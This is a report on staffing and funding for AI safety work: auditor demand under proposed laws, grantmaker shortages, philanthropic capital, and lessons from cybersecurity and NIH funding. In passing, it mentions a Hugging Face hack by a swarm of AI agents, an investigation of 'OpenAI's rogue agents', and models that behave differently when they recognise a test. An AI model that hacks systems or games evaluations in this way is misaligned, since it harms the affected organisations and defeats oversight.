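| Massachusetts, with evaluations of twice the people and twice the weeks | One audit, three evaluations | 161 |
| Permanent teams | One audit, 12 evaluators in place all year | 76 |

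The size and length of an evaluation matter most here, and they are also the least certain inputs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives a sense of how much material there can be. It describes METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse this material. The models saved the investigators an enormous amount of reading, but the investigators then had to check whether the models' answers were true.

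Some evaluators now want permanent teams like those in the last row. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and has started moving towards this.

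Deadlines could push the number of evaluators needed at once above the annual average. The Massachusetts amendment gives all existing large developers the same deadline for their first risk report, and each must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing. If all six publish at the deadline, they will need six teams at once, or 72 people. Legislators could stagger the deadlines without weakening the tests, and about 40 people could then do the year's evaluations.

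### Comparing demand with existing staff

METR has a staff of 35, fewer than the 43 auditors in the Massachusetts example, and it also does its own research. Other evaluators would share the work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, has twelve members, but there seems to be no public count of their combined staff.

The main government bodies are larger than METR on average, but they vary widely in size. By McAleese's September 2025 count, the UK AI Security Institute had 75 FTEs, the European AI Office 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10, though the UK institute has probably grown since. To place a 12-person team in each of the six companies, the US centre would need about seven times the staff it had in that count.

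Even the highest estimate in the table, 161, is small compared with the number of fellows who finish each year, but few fellows could lead an evaluation. If a quarter of the 43 auditors had to be experienced, the regime would need about 11 such people. Hiring them could be hard, even though the earlier estimate puts the number of technical workers with at least five years in the field at about 190. Nearly all of the 190 already have jobs, and those at AI companies could hardly audit their own employers.

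Stricter tests of independence would reduce the pool further. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to one another, to AI companies and to effective altruist funders. It cites the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI and later worked for a philanthropic funder. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Such ties are a reason to demand disclosure, but they do not show that any particular evaluation was biased. They are also hard to avoid, because people learn how companies train and test frontier models mainly by working at or with those companies.

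The Massachusetts amendment would bar an evaluator from depending financially on the company it assesses, but would let it accept a market-rate fee that does not depend on the result. The evaluator would also have to disclose its funders and any recent work for the company. A stricter ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI company would be simpler to enforce, but it would exclude many of the people best able to find a problem.

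### Phasing in the duties

One response to the shortage is to introduce the duties gradually and let government do part of the work in the meantime. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she was working on a bill that would phase in the duties this way. In December, Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

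This gives private evaluators time to grow, but the government would have to recruit from the same small pool of people, probably with lower pay and stricter rules on citizenship and clearance. Many supporters of private auditing favour it because they expect government to be too slow and too poorly funded. State governments have even smaller budgets.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Someone trained on today's tests may need retraining by the time the law applies. Eighteen months is probably enough to teach an experienced engineer to run evaluations, but not to teach a new graduate to judge whether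 the tests are the right ones.

### Recruiting from audit and security firms

The other response is to recruit from professions that already check companies. Irwin notes that private firms audit the accounts of listed companies, and that private assessors will certify how American military contractors protect sensitive information. People from these firms know how to trace a claim to a record, interview reluctant staff, and document a finding well enough to defend it.

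How much this helps depends on the task. An Illinois audit compares a company's conduct with its written plan, which is close to ordinary compliance work. The Massachusetts and federal texts require an audit organisation to have experience employing or contracting technical experts in AI safety, but not every auditor has to be an expert. Both would also allow several organisations to divide the evaluation of models, so an accounting firm could check the company's internal controls while a specialist group tests the model.

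If four of the five people on each audit and four of the 12 on each evaluation came from other professions, the Massachusetts example would need about 27 AI specialists instead of 43. The other eight people on each evaluation, all AI specialists, would still have to design tests, notice when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, and decide how serious a result is.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of how well outside auditors do this work, or how long they take to learn it. METR's search for a security investigator with no background in AI safety is a small step toward one. The companies' choice of auditors this month may be more informative. If they appoint large accounting or security firms, those firms will have to hire or borrow AI specialists, and the number they find will be better evidence of the shortage than any survey so far.

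## Turning money into jobs: funding and the shortage of grantmakers

AI companies will pay the auditors they hire, but many AI safety nonprofits depend on grants, and each grant takes a grantmaker's time. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) described the job after two and a half years at Coefficient Giving. In passive grantmaking, somebody sends a proposal, and the grantmaker investigates it, often suggests changes to the plan or budget, and makes the case for it to senior colleagues. Active grantmaking includes searching for founders to run projects that Coefficient Giving has defined itself. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring.

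Spending therefore depends on staff as well as money. If donors make F dollars available in a year, and each of G grantmakers can direct v dollars, then

spending = min(F, G × v)

Dividing this by the cost of a post gives M, the number of posts the field can pay for. When F is larger than G × v, another donation creates no posts that year, but another grantmaker does. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

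### Whether good projects were waiting

The main evidence that grantmakers are scarcer than money comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team had tripled in a year and that its grants had risen from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought impact per dollar had stayed about the same. It had only three grant investigators, so each directed an average of about $47 million.

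If the team had already been funding all the best projects, the extra $100 million should have gone to worse ones. Under the common assumption that the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, giving 3.5 times as much would reduce that value to 29% of what it was. If quality did not fall, either good projects had been going unfunded or new ones appeared as fast as funding grew.

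The shortage of grantmakers seems to hold back both proposals already submitted and projects nobody has yet proposed. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw the organisation reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its standard, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Mendel recalls a researcher asking him for $10,000 of computing power. He encouraged the researcher to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and then to Theorem, a startup that works on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended.

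But the team's judgement of its own grants is weak evidence. The people who rated the impact had also chosen the projects, and Mendel was writing to recruit colleagues. Many of the 2025 grants were too recent to have produced much. The field was also growing, so some good new projects would have appeared even if the team had stayed the same size. An outside panel could rate grants from both years without knowing the year of each, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

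Coefficient Giving has since found ways to direct more money per person. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, says that the organization committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation.

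Grants have become larger too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund that imply an average grant of $1.7 million in 2025 and $3.2 million in 2026. Each grantmaker can therefore distribute more money, which makes the shortage of grantmakers less limiting. But Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint, and larger grants mostly help organisations that can already use millions of dollars.

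### Who directs the money

Manifund, itself a small funder, has compiled the most detailed public list of AI safety funders. Its figures date from November 1, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Description | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
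| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | Not listed | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, and in 2026 also by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | $0 | $45M | 2 |
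| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for urgent projects | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Funder of academic research | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | About $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Financed by a German technology investor | Not listed | $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | Public platform for donations | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1M | $4M | 1 |
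| Total | | About $570M | About $1,850M | 140 |

The totals count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain because the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November.

Hazell's estimate in March was much lower, at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide who investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent only 20 minutes on it and had little confidence in it, but most of the difference comes from whom each estimate counts. Manifund includes a share of operations and communications staff. Only 43 of the 75 people it lists for Coefficient Giving, or 57%, are on AI grant teams. The same percentage of Manifund's total of 140 would be about 80 people, which is within the range of 70 to 90 that Hazell gave when he included programme leaders, advisers and similar staff. Some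 funders have also grown. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of Longview's funds, says that Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, whereas Manifund found ten people in Longview's AI programme in November.

Neither estimate fully counts people who recommend grants alongside another job. SFF used 12 part-time recommenders in 2026, and about 40 others can each approve faster grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

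If a post costs $500,000 a year, including computing power and overheads, $1.85 billion would pay for 3,700 person-years, or 1,850 posts for two years. The earlier estimate for the whole field in December 2026 was 1,400 to 1,500 FTEs, and many of those people work for companies or governments and need no grant. Some of the money will go to fellowships, events and other costs, but a general lack of donations is probably not limiting the number of posts.

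### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic went public in November, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued it almost 30% lower, based on the latest private share price.

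Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Most of the founders could not give much yet anyway, because lock-up rules restrict when existing shareholders can sell or transfer shares.

| Source | Estimated value | When the money can move |
| --- | --- | --- |
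| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Some shares around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on November 23 | No timetable announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion to $222 billion | Already making grants |

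The range for the OpenAI Foundation reflects different valuations of the company. The lower figure is from Olson's Axios article *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), and the higher one is from a model discussed below.

Most of this money may go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers harmed by AI as an example of what its fund might support, and says the company's safety research will stay in-house. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

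TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion across all causes, or 20 times what the funders in Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

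### A model of how much the field could use

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, July 2026) presents a model meant to narrow Ransohoff's estimate to AI safety. The model starts with $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders and $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, then adjusts for shares that donors cannot yet sell, how fast they give, and the part that goes to other causes.

In the base case of Chuzeville's model, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion, and then stays about level. But the amount the field can responsibly use rises only 4.2-fold, to $0.92 billion. It does not catch up with the available money until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has gone unspent. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast.

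The capacity figure for 2028 already looks too low, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. Some of these commitments will be spent over several years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, for example, covers three. But if the grants in Manifund's list cover two years on average, the 2026 grants would still pay for about $0.93 billion of work a year, before any grants made in 2027 or 2028.

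The baseline is also low, perhaps because Chuzeville defines AI safety strictly. The same inflow would be a 12-fold rise from Manifund's total for 2025.

The model's later years look optimistic because capacity would have to grow about 49% a year from 2028 to reach the projected $14.86 billion in 2035, and the technical workforce has been growing at about half that rate. The table shows how the backlog from 2028 to 2032 changes with both assumptions if $6.84 billion arrives every year.

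| Usable money in 2028 | Capacity grows 49% a year | Capacity grows 25% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.92 billion | $22 billion | $27 billion |
| $1.85 billion | $13 billion | $19 billion |

The top-left figure differs a little from Chuzeville's $20 billion because the grantmaking capacity he assumes does not grow at a constant rate. Doubling the starting capacity and halving its growth almost cancel out, so a backlog near $20 billion is plausible if the money arrives. The backlog could be larger because the model's inflow leaves out existing funders, whose grants would take up some of the capacity.

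It is less certain that the money will arrive. The base case needs $3.17 billion a year for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation, about 13 times what Manifund expects from it in 2026. If only a quarter of the $6.84 billion came, total funding would roughly double from its 2026 level. The field could probably cope with that, since its funding has just tripled in a year.

### Whether to hire more grantmakers

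Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued in May 2026 that when his organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. If a strong candidate declines an offer, the post often stays empty. Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Hazell had once told him grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six years of work experience. He thought the advertisements should say so if this was true, because otherwise thousands of able people would waste time applying. He also named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF had hired people like him for a month or two to evaluate such groups, and he could not see why Coefficient Giving found this so hard.

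Muehlhauser answered that he had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university or graduate school, but could hire only so many before he needed more experienced managers. Hazell agreed that grantmakers need not be senior, though he thought senior people were scarcer. Muehlhauser gave three reasons for the unfunded organisations: some want money from other donors, some uses of money fall below his organisation's standard, and some requests are waiting for a grantmaker to have time to review them. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and the slower work of searching for founders.

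One applicant later posted a rejection email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied. The shortage is therefore of people who meet the standard, and partly of managers to train those who nearly do. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open jobs by mid-October, although the organisation had named staff time as its main limit a month earlier. It may have filled its posts, or its managers may have been unable to take on more staff.

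Whether Coefficient Giving should hire weaker candidates depends on how long the money would otherwise go unspent. Suppose a candidate just below the standard would make grants 70% as valuable as usual, and money loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. If a stronger candidate could spend the money next year, it would keep 80% of its value, so the post should stay empty. If the backlog lasts three years, the money would keep only 51% of its value, so hiring the weaker candidate is better unless supervising them takes too much of a manager's time.

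Another reader questioned whether the field needs more grantmakers. The reader divided about 1,400 FTEs by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers each, or roughly three organisations of ordinary size, which did not seem like a heavy load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if somebody funded them. This is a good answer only if active grantmaking works, and Coefficient Giving has published successful examples of it but no success rate. A third reader pointed out that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are rare, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

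Hiring may also be too slow. Directing $6.84 billion a year would take about 230 additional grantmakers if each handled $30 million, nearly three times the 80 or so working now. If each handled $100 million, it would take 68 more. Some people argue that funders should rely less on choosing projects in advance, because that method needs more staff as funding grows.

Prizes are one alternative. The funder describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. SFF has offered $5 million to $20 million for arranging inspections between frontier AI companies. But winners are paid only after they achieve the result, so prizes suit people who can already afford to do the work. They are also hard to design for open-ended research, where nobody can specify the result in advance.

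Funders can also simplify small grants or give part-time evaluators their own budgets. BlueDot has made nearly 1,300 grants, almost all of them in 2026, with the equivalent of about one full-time person working on them. Decisions in its fastest programme take five days on average. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal by Manifund, describes how four people with budgets to give away provided the first $143,000 for Timaeus, now part of Resolution. Manifund chose this success for an appeal, so it is weak evidence of how such grants turn out on average, but it shows that useful early grants do not always need a full-time grantmaker.

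Part-time evaluation has its own problems. SFF's 2026 round recommended $63 million, more than twice the top of its original estimate. But its organisers acknowledged delays, confusion and complaints from evaluators, and they did not carry out some of the evaluators' recommendations.

### Where money is still short

Some good projects may be unable to get funding even when money is plentiful overall. American law bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and severely restricts their support for lobbying. Anthropic says its fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, but a campaigner who opposes Anthropic's position could hardly rely on the company for funding.

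Donors' preferences also affect what gets funded. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding some causes that Coefficient Giving had supported, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd listed several of these causes, including research on whether AI systems could be conscious, many Republican-leaning think tanks, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear thinking. These groups may need another donor more than another grantmaker.

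Some organisations, including METR and Astralis, refuse money from the major AI companies and their employees. If most new philanthropy comes from Anthropic's staff, independent evaluators will still have to find donors elsewhere.

Small projects also compete for little money. The website grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in 2026 and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it funded only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded in that round. Funding another 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. Larger groups can also have funding gaps. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million, partly to hire more researchers, for a research organisation that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had endorsed.

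The collapse of FTX shows the risk of hiring people before the money arrives. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed the Future Fund, a large new source of grants for AI safety and related causes. When FTX failed in November 2022, the fund closed. A commenter later recalled online that the fund had perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety, and that many people had left their jobs to start organisations. A few months later, more people were competing for the amount of money that had been available before the fund. The commenter guessed that hundreds had made career decisions they would not have made without FTX.

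The damage to total funding did not last. A comment on *Historical EA funding data* attributes the fall in effective altruist grantmaking since 2022 entirely to global health, with funding for other fields stable or growing. But the recovery would have come too late for someone who quit a secure job in 2022 and ran out of savings by the following spring.

Anthropic is a listed company with large revenues, so it is unlikely to collapse suddenly as FTX did. A fall in its share price is more likely. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed 21% lower two trading days later. A crash in AI shares would reduce the wealth of several donors at once, since Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation all hold stakes in AI companies. An organisation with two years' budget in the bank could survive such a crash, but one that had hired based on pledges might have to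 dismiss the people it had just trained.

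## What shortages in cybersecurity and other fields teach

Cybersecurity employers have complained for years of a shortage far larger than the one AI safety employers report. In 2024, ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, estimated that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and, according to Government Technology, that another 4,763,963 were needed. ISC2 called this shortfall the "workforce gap" and stopped publishing it a year later.

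### What the workforce gap measured

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains the old method of estimating the workforce gap. ISC2 asked people in the profession how many staff their organisations needed to secure themselves properly, then subtracted the number of active professionals. An organisation could therefore add to the gap without having a vacancy or the money to fill one.

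If a company has 10 security staff and its manager thinks it needs 15, its gap is five. If it then lays off two people, the gap rises to seven, even though the company is hiring nobody.

Something similar seems to have happened across the profession in 2024. The gap grew by 19.1%, while workforce growth slowed from 8.7% to 0.1%, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024). American employers posted 10% fewer jobs from January to September 2024 than in the same months of 2023, according to Coker (2026), *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that 39% of ISC2's respondents blamed staff shortages on a lack of budget, making it the most common explanation.

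The British government counts differently and finds a much smaller gap. DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024) estimated that the country needed about 11,600 new cybersecurity workers a year and that about 8,100 entered the field in 2023, a shortfall of 3,500. The 2025 edition put the shortfall at 3,800 in a workforce of 143,000.

The British shortfall for one year is under 3% of the workforce, whereas ISC2's gap was 87%. DSIT points out that unmet demand accumulates from year to year. But even if no employer ever gave up on an unfilled post, the last four annual shortfalls in the UK government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025) would add up to only 32,500, or 23% of the workforce. ISC2's figure is global, but geography alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

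ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025 because its respondents now ranked missing skills above missing people. Of the 16,029 people it surveyed, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. But 33% said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about skills from a survey of about 1,000 people. Both organisations have an interest in this diagnosis, because SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certifications.

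Anyone who asks AI safety organisations how many people they need could repeat ISC2's mistake. If METR wanted to grow to five times its current 35 people, ISC2's method would record a gap of 140, whether or not METR had advertised any posts. That figure would still be more meaningful for METR than for most security teams, because METR says it can raise the money.

### Why juniors cannot find work

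Employers can report a shortage of millions of workers while graduates struggle to find a first job, because few of the people employers say they need are beginners. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that job postings with senior titles in the G7 countries grew by 65%, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%.

British data suggest that more beginners enter cybersecurity each year than there are entry-level openings. According to the UK government, about 9,100 people a year join the recruitment pool: 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from certification courses and private training, and 600 apprentices. Employers posted an average of 2,698 core cybersecurity jobs a month in 2024, and 17% of demand was for people with less than a year of experience. If that share applies to all core postings, employers advertised about 5,500 entry-level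 jobs that year.

The same calculation gives about 10,600 for the year before. Someone who checked the job market and sensibly chose a cybersecurity course in 2022 or 2023 could still have graduated to find half as many openings.

The figures are only roughly comparable, because some employers hire without advertising and some people on certification courses already have jobs. Still, the pattern resembles the surplus of fellows in AI safety.

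AI safety has a smaller pool of experienced outsiders to draw on than cybersecurity does. In Britain's cybersecurity companies, 28% of recruits came from other kinds of work and only 15% were starting their careers. A network administrator already knows much of what a security analyst needs to know. AI safety can recruit engineers in much the same way, but few other occupations teach people to choose good research questions in alignment.

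The two fields also differ in who pays. Companies pay for cybersecurity from their own budgets and can cut spending on it when profits fall, even if their managers still think they need more staff. Many AI safety nonprofits rely on donors, who currently have more money than their grantmakers can easily give out. Cybersecurity's recent shortage of funded posts is therefore a poor guide to what now limits hiring in AI safety, though it would be a better one if donations fell.

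### What training schemes achieved

Britain's annual shortfall of cybersecurity workers fell from 11,100 to 3,500 between two editions of the government's study. Most of that fall of 7,600 probably came from weaker demand rather than more training. The number of cybersecurity graduates grew by about 20% in a year, but that is only about 1,000 extra people. Core job postings fell by another third in the following year.

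The American government has gone further than most funders by linking training to a job. Its CyberCorps programme, established in 2000, pays students' tuition and a stipend in return for work in a government cybersecurity post. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) describes how this broke down when federal agencies stopped hiring and some withdrew job offers. Graduates who find no qualifying job within 18 months must repay their grants as loans, which CyberScoop reports often reach six figures.

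In response, the government planned to extend the deadlines for many graduates. An official told MeriTalk during the 2025 shutdown that nobody had yet been moved into repayment. A CSET study recommended that the programme and the government make hiring more predictable and work harder to keep recipients. It also noted that a focus on four-year degrees may exclude community college graduates who have the skills for the work.

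An AI safety funder could copy the useful part of CyberCorps by arranging jobs before training begins. The funder would need employers who can commit to posts a year or two ahead, which is difficult for a nonprofit funded by short grants. AI safety fellows at least do not have to repay their stipends if they don't find a job.

Skills frameworks are cheaper than scholarships, but the evidence about them is mostly opinion. The UK Cyber Security Council has produced professional standards and a career framework that describes the different specialisms. When the UK government interviewed employers, trainers and others about them, people liked the clear progression routes and thought the standards would reassure employers. They also worried that the standards duplicated existing qualifications and pushed people to specialise too early. These interviews cannot show whether the framework helped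 anyone get a job.

A skills framework would help AI safety most with jobs whose tasks are fairly stable, such as operations or compliance auditing. It would help least with research leads, since there is no agreed test for research taste. Skills in AI may also change faster than a standards body can describe them.

Cybersecurity offers conflicting evidence on that speed. SC Media reports that the share of G7 postings requiring AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. But in the American data that Coker describes, the share mentioning AI or machine learning stayed at about 15%. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, but Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reports only about 2,400 of them, or 1% of the 235,786 cybersecurity jobs advertised in the first nine months of 2026. AI companies, however, advertise for security skills in nearly half of their listings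 on the 80,000 Hours board.

### A partial success in Britain

British cybersecurity has also grown quickly by some measures, despite the complaints. ITPro's *‘Really positive signs’* reports that the number of cybersecurity jobs has tripled since 2021, which would mean growth of at least 25% a year. The government's workforce estimate grew by only 2 to 5% a year between 2022 and 2024, so the tripling probably depends on a narrower definition of cybersecurity jobs.

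Growth in the number of companies is better documented. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* counts 2,603 cybersecurity firms, up 20% in a year, with revenue up 11%.

But new firms start small, and the typical British cybersecurity business has only three or four people in security roles. At that size, the 438 additional firms would employ about 1,500 people, or 2% of the sector's 69,600 full-time equivalents. The same number of founders would expand AI safety by a larger percentage, because the field is much smaller. But AI safety lacks the customers that cybersecurity has, so new organisations would mostly need grants.

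### What happened after medical research funding doubled

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, and then held it nearly level. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research. They argue that the doubling made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

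During the boom, universities expanded and hired many young researchers whose salaries depended on grants. These researchers then needed grants of their own. NIH's statistics show that applications for research project grants rose from about 35,000 in 2003 to about 46,000 in 2006, while the share that NIH funded fell from 30% to 20%.

Most of that fall came from the extra applicants. NIH made about 10,500 awards in 2003 and 9,200 in 2006. If the number of applications had stayed at 35,000, NIH would still have funded 26% of them in 2006.

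The number of awards fell even though the budget did not, because most of each year's money was already committed to grants from earlier years. If grants last L years and the budget has been growing at a steady rate g, then in the first year without growth the number of new grants falls by

1 − (1 + g)^−(L − 1)

This is because the only money available comes from the grants that are ending, and funders awarded those when the budget was smaller.

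| Growth before the budget levels off | Fall in new grants, two-year grants | Fall in new grants, four-year grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% a year (doubling in ten years) | 7% | 19% |
| 15% a year (doubling in five years) | 13% | 34% |
| 25% a year | 20% | 49% |

NIH's awards fell by less than the table implies, partly because its budget still rose slightly in cash terms. Even so, the formula gives a reason to prefer slower growth. Doubling a budget over ten years instead of five leaves fewer people stranded if the growth stops.

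Older scientists coped better, since they had established laboratories and long publication records. The average scientist with a PhD won a first major NIH grant at about 36 in 1980 and at about 42 by the mid-2000s. The average age had been rising since long before the doubling, so the doubling did not cause the rise, but five years of exceptional growth did not reverse it.

A similar calculation applies to jobs in AI safety. In the cautious estimate of fellows' job prospects, a technical workforce of 600 had 210 openings in a year. If growth then stopped, the workforce would stay at 750 and have only 75 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Fellowships would keep training people at the rate that suited the boom until their organisers or funders cut places.

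The organisers of a three-month fellowship can shrink their next cohort, which lets them cut training much faster than universities could. A biomedical researcher may spend a decade on a doctorate and postdoctoral work, so many of the applicants of 2006 had started training before anyone knew that growth would end. Fellows who can program also have many other possible employers, whereas a specialist in one disease may have few outside universities and drug companies.

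AI safety is also more exposed than medical research because a crash in AI shares could shrink its funding. Medical research had trouble even when its budget stayed level.

### Whether more money buys research or higher pay

When funding grows, some of the new money may only raise the pay of existing researchers. Goolsbee (1998) tested this with American data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most research spending goes to salaries, and people cannot become physicists quickly. If the government spends more while the number of scientists hardly changes, employers bid up their pay.

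Goolsbee compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large official household survey, using data from 1968 to 1994 (Postrel, 1999, *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*). Pay rose significantly with federal spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases, so a general rise in engineers' pay is less likely to explain the result.

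Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. He wrote that a "significant fraction" of the money went to higher salaries. Postrel made the stronger claim that most of it did. Goolsbee also argued that the government crowds out private research, because companies without federal contracts must pay the higher wages too.

Later evidence challenges this last claim. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used changes in defence spending to isolate the effect of public research money on industries in rich countries and on French firms. A 10% increase in government funding led to 5 to 6% more privately funded research. Their analysis of wages and employment suggested that companies hired more researchers rather than just paying the same ones more.

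The two findings are compatible. Public money can raise wages and still lead companies to do more research, for example by producing discoveries they can build on. As Goolsbee acknowledged, higher pay also attracts students who will qualify years later. Van Reenen's work on both questions suggests that a large research budget can be valuable even if a sudden increase is wasteful.

How much a funder loses to higher pay depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage increase in the number of workers when pay rises by 1%. If spending on a group's salaries rises by x%, then approximately

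increase in pay = x / (1 + ε)

increase in workers = xε / (1 + ε)

If the elasticity of labor supply is 4, a 10% increase in spending raises pay by about 2% and the number of workers by about 8%, while at an elasticity of 0.25 pay rises by about 8% and the number of workers by only 2%. Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for any part of the AI safety workforce, but it is probably closer to 4 for juniors and to 0.25 for research leads.

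Goolsbee's result should apply only weakly to machine-learning engineers. The American government was a dominant buyer of aeronautical engineering, so its spending could raise engineers' wages. AI safety employers are a tiny part of the market for machine-learning engineers, so they have to pay the rate other companies set, and their own hiring barely changes it. But they are most of the market for alignment research leads, and their offers set salaries there.

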